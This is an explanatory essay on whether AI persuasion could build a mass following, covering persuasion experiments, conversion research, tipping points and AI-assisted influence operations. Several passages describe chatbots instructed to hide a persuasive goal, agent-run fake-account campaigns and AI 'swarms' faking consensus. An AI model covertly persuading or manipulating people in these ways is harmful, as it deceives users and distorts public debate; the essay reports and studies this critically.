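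## Do persuasive conversations add up to a mass following?

One conversation with an AI can change a political opinion, sometimes by a lot, but a mass following needs lasting adherents. Most persuasion experiments end long before they could show whether anyone becomes one, though a few recent experiments follow people for months or observe them outside a survey. Research on religious conversion provides some of the missing evidence.

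### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

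When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by 8.3 points on average relative to a control group. When they told it to focus on facts and evidence, the figure rose to 10.6, the best result of the eight strategies they tried. The model was less persuasive than with the basic instruction when told to use moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which involves asking about people's experiences and listening. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

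The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. But a model that researchers told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

Giving the models people's earlier answers, their reasons and sometimes details such as age and party added a surprisingly small 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text, could make more difference: two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained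 a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. This raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with the older of the two versions of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore wouldn't need one of the largest models to get most of the effect.

Studies disagree on how much the back-and-forth matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle (2025) tested GPT-4 on immigration and school policy in the United States and found that tailoring and interaction added little to a single generic message. The studies used different models and issues, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

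Elections are a harder test because voters already know the candidates. Before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and explained their preferences in writing. The researchers gave these explanations to the chatbot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Trump supporters shifted by almost four points after only about six minutes of conversation. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this shift at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

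In Canada and Poland, roughly one person in ten switched their voting intention, according to Vanguard. Americans shifted less, perhaps because they had been hearing about Trump for years.

Chatbots' advantage over ordinary campaigning seems to be recent. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found a chatbot about as persuasive as a video of a person making the case. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

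### Against the best humans available

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The study was designed to give the humans a good chance of winning. The strongest were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2.

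Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points. The AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

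Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This shift can fall well short of conversion, because someone who starts at 45 on a 100-point scale needs to move only six points to count as a supporter.

*Just the Facts* (2026) slightly complicates this explanation. In its experiments, an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories. Asking the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, without detectably weakening the effect. The two results can be reconciled. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, and cutting claims from 37 to 12 reduces it by 4.2 points, then cutting them from 26 to 18 should reduce it by only about 1.5 points, which the conspiracy experiment was too small to detect reliably.

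In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect either. But in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a much more damning warning did reduce persuasion. It quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal. People may not mind an open advocate but may discount one they know was told to deceive them. If so, an AI that preaches openly might still persuade people, while a secret campaign would be very vulnerable to a leak of its instructions.

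### What is left months later

After a persuasive conversation, people's opinions tend to move back toward where they started. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some of their participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained, a little less than Rand's rough figure of half. The researchers who ran the contest with experts followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

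After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with only 5% of the humans'. The decay also seems to slow down, so a small part of the change may last. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, as the one-month figure might suggest, almost nothing would be left after ten months. But an average shift of two points is much weaker than devotion, and we can't tell from the survey whether everyone moved slightly or a few people moved a lot. The second would be far more useful to someone trying to start a movement.

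Might repetition build the effect up? Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives to the next one. The total after each conversation then approaches

$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 16.7$$

points and stops there, however many months the conversations continue. The real ceiling could be higher, because decay slows, or lower, because people get bored with an argument they have already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things that researchers still need to test.

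They also tested whether persuasion would lead people to act. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. The AI used facts about what donations achieve, because earlier work had found that what changes attitudes does not necessarily change behaviour. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 and found no detectable effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

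So the AI could get people to act, at least once and when little was required of them. Followers of an ideology have to make repeated sacrifices, usually of their own money and time, and often for a cause much less popular with their neighbours than Save the Children.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment more directly relevant to winning adherents. Researchers instructed an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI reliably made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This may be partly because people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. Still, if the result holds more widely, an AI might be good at weakening people's attachment to their old beliefs but poor at producing the conviction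 that a movement needs. Some people whose beliefs weaken might be open to a new ideology, but others would probably just care less about politics.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments put people into a conversation designed to persuade them. Barnes and Amodei instead had in mind an AI that influences people gradually, during conversations they were going to have anyway. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a version of this in a field experiment, a randomised test in people's ordinary lives.

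Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

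The third group makes this result much more informative than an ordinary failure to find an effect, because it shows that people could change their minds on this issue and that the measurement could detect it. If the groups were about equal in size, a basic comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of only about 0.09 standard deviations. The true effect of the covert chatbot could then be zero, or perhaps 0.12, but it could hardly be near 0.36.

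This is strong evidence against the common fear that whoever controls a chatbot could shift its users' opinions on an issue within a couple of months by quietly slanting its answers. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

Kalla's result is weaker evidence about an AI with more freedom. The chatbot waited for the topic to arise, and most people presumably don't talk to a chatbot about economic policy very often. The effect may have been small because the chatbot had few chances to persuade people, even if it was persuasive when the topic came up. A chatbot that steered conversations towards its doctrine would get more chances, though its users might notice and leave.

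The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas someone building a movement would rather begin with people who half agree. People used the research chatbot for only eight weeks, while Barnes and Amodei describe months or years of companionship. The experiment is some evidence against their scenario, since one might have expected an effect to begin by then, but an emotional bond could change the result.

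If the 1-point difference is real and held across 100 million users, a million more of them would give the answer the chatbot favoured. That could matter a great deal in a close referendum, but it would matter less for an ideology, because changing someone's answer to one question doesn't make them an adherent.

Covert AI accounts did much better on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, but people go there to hear opposing views. The experiment is also a poor guide to lasting change. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), which analyses the accounts' tactics, describes the experiment as discontinued, and a user who says right away that a reply changed their mind may well change it back.

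### What happened in the 2026 midterms

A few campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. According to Tadepalli, who cites a CBS News report, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, though by text that might mean a handful of messages over an evening.

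For every 100,000 voters contacted, that comes to 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Suppose, generously, that one in ten of those who replied switched sides, as in Canada and Poland. The campaign would take 170 votes from its opponent, changing the margin by 340 votes, or about a third of a percentage point. At the American rate of one in 25, the change would be about 0.14 points. These figures come from one campaign, and others may have done better. But they fit the argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and suggest that chatbots would decide only very close races.

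Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans spent about 90% of it. Tadepalli also reasons that if AI messages changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This inference is much weaker evidence than the reply rates. Polls can miss because some kinds of voter are less willing to answer, because pollsters misjudge who will turn out, and because people make up their minds late in response to the news. Bogus respondents in online polls that anyone can join are another possible source of error, and Pew Research Center (2026) tested how removing them changes estimates of turnout and vote choice. A polling error is the sum of all such causes. If AI advertisements moved the margin one point towards Republicans while everything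 else moved it five points the other way, the polls would miss by the four points that Tadepalli cites.

A poll taken in October also already includes anyone whom an advertisement persuaded in September, so only persuasion in the last days before the election would show up as polling error. And the failure of advertisements with AI-generated pictures or video is weak evidence about conversations, where AI has its advantage. Tadepalli may well be right that AI persuasion did little in 2026, but the polling error would look much the same if AI persuasion had moved the margin by a point or two.

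The election also didn't show what the assistants people already use could achieve if they tried to promote a candidate, because ChatGPT almost never recommended one before the vote. Researchers at Princeton had 160 people in five closely contested states put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that before the vote, it suggested a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice. When the researchers repeated the exercise after the vote, asking whom people should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616.

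### How people actually join

Research on conversion gives a different reason to doubt that persuasive conversations add up to a mass following. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small group in the San Francisco area, among the first American followers of the Unification Church, a new religion founded in Korea. The group's missionary had given talks and sent out press releases, and the group later tried radio announcements and public meetings, but these efforts won almost no converts. The missionary's first converts were housewives who had become her friends when she lodged with one of them. Some of their husbands joined next, followed by some of the husbands' friends from work.

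In 1965, Lofland and Stark described several conditions for conversion, including lasting tension in a person's life and a habit of looking for religious answers. Their most influential claim was that people joined when their ties to members came to outweigh their ties to outsiders. Many who found the doctrine interesting never joined, and others who first thought it odd came to accept it after growing close to believers. Converts later tended to explain their conversion by talking about the doctrine.

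This was one small group, and researchers who look for friendships among converts will usually find some. Stark and William Bainbridge later got better numbers from the records of Mormon missionaries. About one in a thousand calls on strangers eventually led to a conversion, while about half of the people missionaries first met in the home of a Mormon friend or relative converted. The comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because members invite the friends who already seem interested, but a 500-fold difference is large enough that friendship could still have a substantial effect.

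An AI that contacts strangers is like a missionary going door to door, except that each contact costs almost nothing. Chen and colleagues projected that nationwide advertising would produce 1.1 million conversations. At the missionaries' rate for strangers, about one convert per 1,000, those conversations would produce about 1,100 converts. The number could be much higher, because many doorstep calls end before any conversation starts, or much lower, because strangers who show interest in the missionaries' message go on to meet them and a congregation in person. But a thousand converts is a plausible order of magnitude, and many religions started with fewer.

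What happens next depends mostly on the converts and the people around them. In Lofland and Stark's account, the converts would have to form close ties with each other and then bring in their own friends. It is an open question whether closeness to an AI can replace closeness to other members. A companion chatbot might give someone affection and a listener every evening, which is some of what the early Unification Church offered. It has no friends or relatives to introduce them to, though it could introduce its users to one another.

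The same research helps explain why opinion effects fade so quickly, because an experiment that recruits strangers one at a time doesn't give them a group of fellow believers to return to.

### When a minority can tip everyone else

Once a movement is large enough, other people may go along because it has become awkward not to, so it doesn't have to convert everybody one by one. In 2018, Damon Centola and three colleagues tested how large a committed minority has to be before others go along.

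The researchers recruited 194 people for ten online groups. In each round, the website paired participants up and showed them a photograph of a face to name. They earned money if they chose the same name. Nobody could see the whole group, yet after enough rounds everyone in a group was using the same name. Then the researchers brought in confederates who always used a different one. When the confederates made up less than about 25% of the group, the others kept the old name. At about 25% or more, they generally switched. In one case, adding a single confederate turned failure into success, much as a single person's threshold decided the outcome in Granovetter's riot.

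Needing only a quarter of the population is encouraging for a movement that wants a majority, but the figure is easy to misread. The confederates in the experiment never wavered because the researchers had told them not to. In a country with 60 million adults, a movement would need 15 million people who stuck to the new belief through years of disapproval. The experiment also can't show how a minority reaches that size, because it starts with the minority already in place.

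Names for a face are also easy to change. Participants' only reason to prefer one name over another was that others were using it and they were paid for matching. People have other reasons to keep a religion or a political outlook, and can often live peacefully beside neighbours who disagree, so the threshold for beliefs like these, if there is one, would probably be higher. Even for names, the threshold may not always be 25%, since Centola and colleagues' own model predicts that it varies with how far back people remember earlier rounds.

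On the other hand, the one-quarter threshold applies to the people someone deals with, who may be far fewer than a whole country. Five committed members make up a quarter of a 20-person workplace. An ideology might take hold in a profession, a campus or a town while it has few followers nationally, then spread from there.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeated the naming game in 2025 with groups of 24 to 200 AI models instead of people. The models settled on shared conventions without central direction, and a committed minority of models could overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied greatly between models and depended on which convention was already in place.

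The result shows that tipping points can arise among AI agents, which matters if agents increasingly deal with each other. It is not a second measurement of the human threshold, because a language model in the game remembers only a few recent rounds and has no friends, reputation or past to protect. An AI that used such simulations to estimate how many adherents it needed in a real town could get almost any answer, depending on the model it chose.

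### Stark's arithmetic

If a movement grows through personal ties, its size depends on a small number repeated many times. Stark worked this out for early Christianity in his 1996 book *The Rise of Christianity*. He supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% per decade. After 31 decades, in the year 350, there would be

$$1{,}000 \times 1.4^{31} \approx 33.9 \text{ million}$$

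of them, more than half of the roughly 60 million people he took to be living in the Roman Empire.

Growth of 40% per decade is about 3.4% a year, or an annual net gain of one person for every 29 members, counting births as well as converts. A group can grow that fast without exceptional preachers. Stark noted that the Mormon church had grown at a similar rate, 43% per decade, over about a century.

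The movement would have stayed very small for a long time. In the year 100 there would have been about 7,500 Christians in the whole empire, and in 200 about 218,000, fewer than four people in every thousand. Someone judging the movement after its first century would reasonably have called it a failure. Nearly half of the final total would have arrived in the last 20 years.

Stark did not measure the 40%. He chose it because it connects a plausible starting number to historians' estimates for the fourth century, and real growth was surely uneven. His calculation shows that Christianity could have become a majority religion without mass conversions, but it can't show that this is how it happened. It's also very sensitive to the rate:

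| Net growth per decade | Members after 31 decades, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19,000 |
| 20% | 285,000 |
| 30% | 3.4 million |
| 40% | 34 million |
| 50% | 288 million |

The last figure is nearly five times the population of the empire, so growth at that rate would have had to slow down long before the end. Raising the rate from 30% to 40%, which means ten extra members per hundred every decade, makes the total about ten times larger. That is the difference between a large minority religion and the religion of an empire.

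Losses have the same effect as slower recruitment. Let $g$ be the share of new members gained each decade and $l$ the share lost, both relative to the membership at the start of the decade. Then

$$N = 1{,}000 \times (1 + g - l)^{31}.$$

If a movement gains 40 people for every 100 members each decade but 10 leave, it ends with 3.4 million members instead of the 34 million it would have if no one left. If 20 leave, it ends with 285,000, and if 40 leave, it never grows. Losing 10% in a decade means only about one member in a hundred leaves each year, which might be hard to notice.

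One way an AI could change these sums is by starting the movement with many more members. At Stark's rate, growing from 1,000 members to a million takes about 205 years, which an AI could skip by recruiting the first million directly. But if members then drifted away faster than they brought in others, and the total shrank by 20% per decade, only about 1,000 would be left after 310 years.

The other possibility is a faster cycle. A movement that grew by 40% per year, rather than per decade, would go from 1,000 members to 34 million in 31 years. Every 100 members would have to recruit 40 more people than they lost each year, and there would have to be enough receptive people left to find. An AI might help members meet and stay in touch, or notice who was about to leave. No persuasion experiment has measured any of this, since none has tracked whether the people an AI persuaded went on to recruit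 anyone.

Based on the few figures available, building a mass following seems to depend heavily on keeping people. In the contest with expert persuaders, 14% of the AI's effect remained after about ten months. If a movement lost members at that rate, each one who stayed would have to recruit about six others in that time to keep the movement the same size. Members of a real movement would probably stay longer because of their ties to each other.

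## Can an AI create or amplify events and sustain a campaign?

Stark's growth rate of 40% per decade is an average. Movements tend to grow in bursts, often around a strike, a killing or a march, and such events can bring in people whom conversation hasn't persuaded.

One reason is that a crowd shows people how many others agree with them, which people in Kuran's model otherwise have to guess. Suppose everyone in a town would join the opposition if they thought 30% of the others would, but they all think the figure is 5%. If a big march convinces them that it is 30%, they all join, although nobody likes the government any less than before. A march that attracted only a dozen people would make them guess lower and stay at home.

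Events also give a grievance a focus. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods, and within a month protests had driven the president out of the country. People had long complained about unemployment and police harassment, but now those in different towns had the same thing to protest about at the same time. But nine months earlier another street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had set himself on fire in the city of Monastir, and no national uprising followed.

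Other events force a choice. A worker with mixed feelings about a union can avoid taking a side for years, but when a strike begins, they have to decide whether to cross the picket line.

A study of Tea Party rallies offers some of the best evidence that events matter in themselves and don't just reflect a mood that was spreading anyway. On 15 April 2009, supporters of this new conservative movement rallied across the United States. Andreas Madestam and three colleagues later compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it stayed dry. The rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so later differences probably came from the size of the rallies. Where it stayed dry, the local movement was stronger afterwards, more people supported its positions, and Republicans won more votes in 2010. Each additional protester brought in more than one additional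 Republican vote.

That is a good reason for a campaigner to want events. But the rain only changed attendance at rallies that activists had already decided to hold, so we can't infer from it whether an outsider could bring about a rally that nobody had planned.

### Staging, exploiting and inventing events

A "pseudo-event", a term from the historian Daniel Boorstin, is an event that people stage mainly so that the press will report it. The main example in his early 1960s book *The Image* is a hotel whose owners want more prestige. They celebrate the hotel's thirtieth anniversary instead of hiring a better chef. They put a banker and a preacher on the organizing committee and hold a banquet, and the newspapers report how much the hotel has done for the town. The banquet is real, and it helps make its own message true, because a hotel that can attract such guests must have some standing.

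A campaigner can also exploit an event that would have happened anyway, or invent one. Staging an event is the hardest of the three for an AI because people have to turn up. Exploiting one mostly takes speed and a message that fits it. Inventing one takes only a believable video or document, which AI can make cheaply.

In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. AI tools can therefore give an invented event what looks like an independent source, without involving a journalist or a witness.

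People may talk about such a story without believing it. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, discuss a study that followed false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. They note that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change beliefs. Someone who searches for a story has noticed it, but may be looking it up because they doubt it. That search would count as a success for an operation seeking attention, but it wouldn't show that a movement had gained an adherent.

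### Two rallies in Houston

The best-known case of outsiders creating an event online predates today's AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran two Facebook pages that called opposing groups to an Islamic centre in Houston on 21 May 2016. One page, Heart of Texas, announced a protest against the "Islamification" of Texas. The other, United Muslims of America, announced a rally in support of the centre at the same place and time. About a dozen people came to the protest, and several dozen came to oppose it.

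Nobody from the agency had to attend the rallies. Senator Richard Burr said at a 2017 hearing that the advertisements for them had cost about $200. An organiser can therefore bring people onto the street remotely and for very little money, and an AI could presumably do the same.

It was still a small event. Heart of Texas had about 250,000 followers by the time Facebook closed it, so fewer than one in 10,000 turned up, though many followers lived far from Houston. The agency promoted dozens of other rallies in the United States. Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference found that some drew few people or none, while others drew hundreds. Most of the people who came seem to have already held their views, and the agency gave them a time and place to gather. The agency left no lasting movement in Houston.

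The agency's online posts don't seem to have changed many minds either. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues published a study of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users whom pollsters had surveyed more than once during the 2016 campaign. They worked out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each user's feed. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strongly Republican. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could see about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

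The study was not a randomised experiment and could have missed a small effect. It also covered Twitter, whereas the agency organised the Houston rallies on Facebook, and a rally might affect people who never saw a post about it. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a campaign by how many people could have seen it.

### How far a message travels

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI rated the operations described below.

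| Category | How far the message gets | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese-linked posts against American data centres |
| 2 | Several platforms or communities, but little pickup by real people | Iranian comments on the US-Iran war |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some pickup by real people | A false institute promoted from Russia |
| 4 | News outlets beyond social media | Articles by seven invented journalists |
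| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A change of policy, violence or other concrete action | None so far |

The scale doesn't measure belief, so an operation can reach Category 5 without convincing anybody, for example if it spreads a rumour and a minister goes on television to deny it.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI first put one Russian-linked operation in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM (the French agency that tracks foreign interference) and others later found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

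The data-centre campaign exploited an existing grievance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans opposed having a data centre nearby than a nuclear power plant. The campaign agreed with a large part of the public but had almost no success. If opposition to data centres keeps growing, people could easily credit the campaign with a trend that was happening without it.

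### False journalists and a false think tank

The operation that OpenAI rated highest brought about a real event. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes this Russian operation, which the company named Dark Clark. Its operators said in internal reports that they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a nationalist leader, while many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews.

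According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The event was a pseudo-event in Boorstin's sense, except that the people who staged it didn't know its purpose.

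The same operation exploited anti-government protests that were already under way in Bolivia in May. It spread a fake recording in which an official of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report based on NBC's coverage. The denial shows that the rumour reached the government, but not that anyone joined the protests because of it.

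As far as anyone knows, people planned all this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fake material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that the October operations resembled complex operations from before AI, but used AI "to make some of the workflows easier".

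The rise in the ratings does not by itself show that AI has made operations much more effective. None of the five operations that OpenAI reported on in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). By October 2026 the highest score was 5, but the operation that received it used AI mainly for paperwork. Its success in Peru depended on a forged identity and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians.

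AI made more difference to an Iranian operation described in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (in a report republished by KJZZ) that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators also generated masses of social media comments, but these typically got only single- or double-digit likes and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

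OpenAI has observed that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, the pattern is partly true by definition, because appearing in the news puts an operation in Category 4. Still, the pattern fits the argument that trust is scarcer than text. The Iranian operators, for example, got further by using a small magazine's reputation than by posting under invented names.

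An invented reputation was less effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's listed experts included a woman who did not know the site was using her name and two men who had died before the institute existed. The institute disputes the claim that it isn't a legitimate think tank. Most posts promoting it got few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

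### Campaigns run by agents

People organised those operations. In September 2026 the New York Times (in an article The Indian Express carried in shortened form) reported on campaigns in which AI agents did much more. American officials and security researchers attributed the campaigns to Iran, China and two private companies in Israel. Hundreds of agents, built on Chinese models that anyone can download, opened fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with political posts, with minimal human involvement.

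The Iranian campaign worried officials most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and attacked the Republican Party. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. Even if every follower was a real American adult who followed only one of the accounts, they would make up about three in every 10,000 American adults. If they attended a rally at the same rate as the followers of Heart of Texas did, about four would come.

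The officials traced one of the Israeli campaigns to IntelEye, a firm in Tel Aviv. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the campaign was an experiment to test the safety of AI models and that the firm does not run influence campaigns. Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟*, an Arabic summary of the same reporting, adds that the firm bought 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 of them active, and that the accounts had limited success in engaging users.

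These campaigns seem to have been cruder than the word "agent" might suggest. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had made influence operations faster and larger, while their quality and sophistication remained low. The agents of 2026 automated more of the work, but it was mostly the same work of opening accounts, posting and replying. That is a real advance for operators who used to pay many people to do it, though it doesn't show that the agents could choose a better strategy than those people did.

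The same doubt applies to fake news sites. In September 2026, Anthropic exposed a network of about 70 AI-run sites that had published at least 318 articles about the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) reports that the company traced the network to a French advertising agency. A Congolese fact-checker told Global Voices that his team had not grasped the scale of the operation until then. He took this as a sign that such campaigns are hard to catch, and he may be right, since local journalists have little money and unreliable electricity. But the sites averaged fewer than five known articles each, and fact-checkers could also have missed the network because hardly anyone was reading it.

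Few studies could show whether an AI can amplify events or sustain a campaign. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to public information and found that only nine claimed to measure its impact. One of the better attempts, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), compared a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This is a gain in output, possibly a large one, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose to read the articles, because its participants had no choice.

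DiResta (2026) similarly concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they change public opinion.

### Coordination and swarms

Luca Luceri and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether AI agents could coordinate a campaign without anyone directing each move (*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, 2025). In their simulated social network, some agents ran an influence campaign and others posed as ordinary users. According to the training company AI CERTs, a strategy emerged from an instruction as simple as supporting one candidate.

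The experiment varied how organised the campaigning agents were. In the simplest version, the agents shared a goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the next, they knew their teammates, and in the most organised version they also discussed strategy and voted on it. More organised agents amplified each other's posts more closely in time, repeated more similar messages and took up hashtags faster. But agents that only knew their teammates coordinated nearly as much as those that also held discussions and votes.

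Coordination that once took a manager and a schedule may now take little more than a list of names. The simulation doesn't show that the campaign would work on people, because the audience members were also language models. The agents also didn't have to choose the campaign's goal, keep it going for months or recover from a scandal.

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned that such abilities could produce "AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and change their approach as people respond. Older bot networks could be detected because they posted the same text at the same moment. Members of a swarm could argue in different voices and take part in an online community for months before promoting anything. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus, in which people change their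 views because everyone around them seems to have done so.

The worry fits what researchers know about complex contagion. Suppose someone would adopt a belief once five regulars in their online group had. Five convincing personas would be enough, and the person would never know that no human in the group had adopted it before them. Personas are less likely to be enough when a belief is dangerous or demanding, because personas share none of the risk.

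A swarm can make 5% support look like 30% while everyone stays online, but its personas can't attend a march, where people can count the crowd. The march can still succeed if enough real people believe the movement is popular and turn up, much as some of the falsely popular songs in the Music Lab follow-up became popular in fact. If too few come, the march reveals how weak the movement is. A careful planner might prefer petitions or boycotts, which don't require a visible crowd, but these put less pressure on the undecided.

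The swarm warning is mainly about what is becoming possible. The Iranian accounts resemble an early version of such a swarm, since they posed as local people and were run by agents, but having followers falls far short of getting an online community to adopt a belief.

### Has an AI planned an event itself?

An AI has organised at least one small gathering. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, tried to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They chose a park in San Francisco and publicised the event, and 23 people came. So lacking a body doesn't entirely prevent an AI from organising an event. But people at Sage set the goal, a volunteer helped on the day, and the guests knew that AI had organised the event, which is probably why they came. Attending didn't require them to overcome social pressure or take a side.

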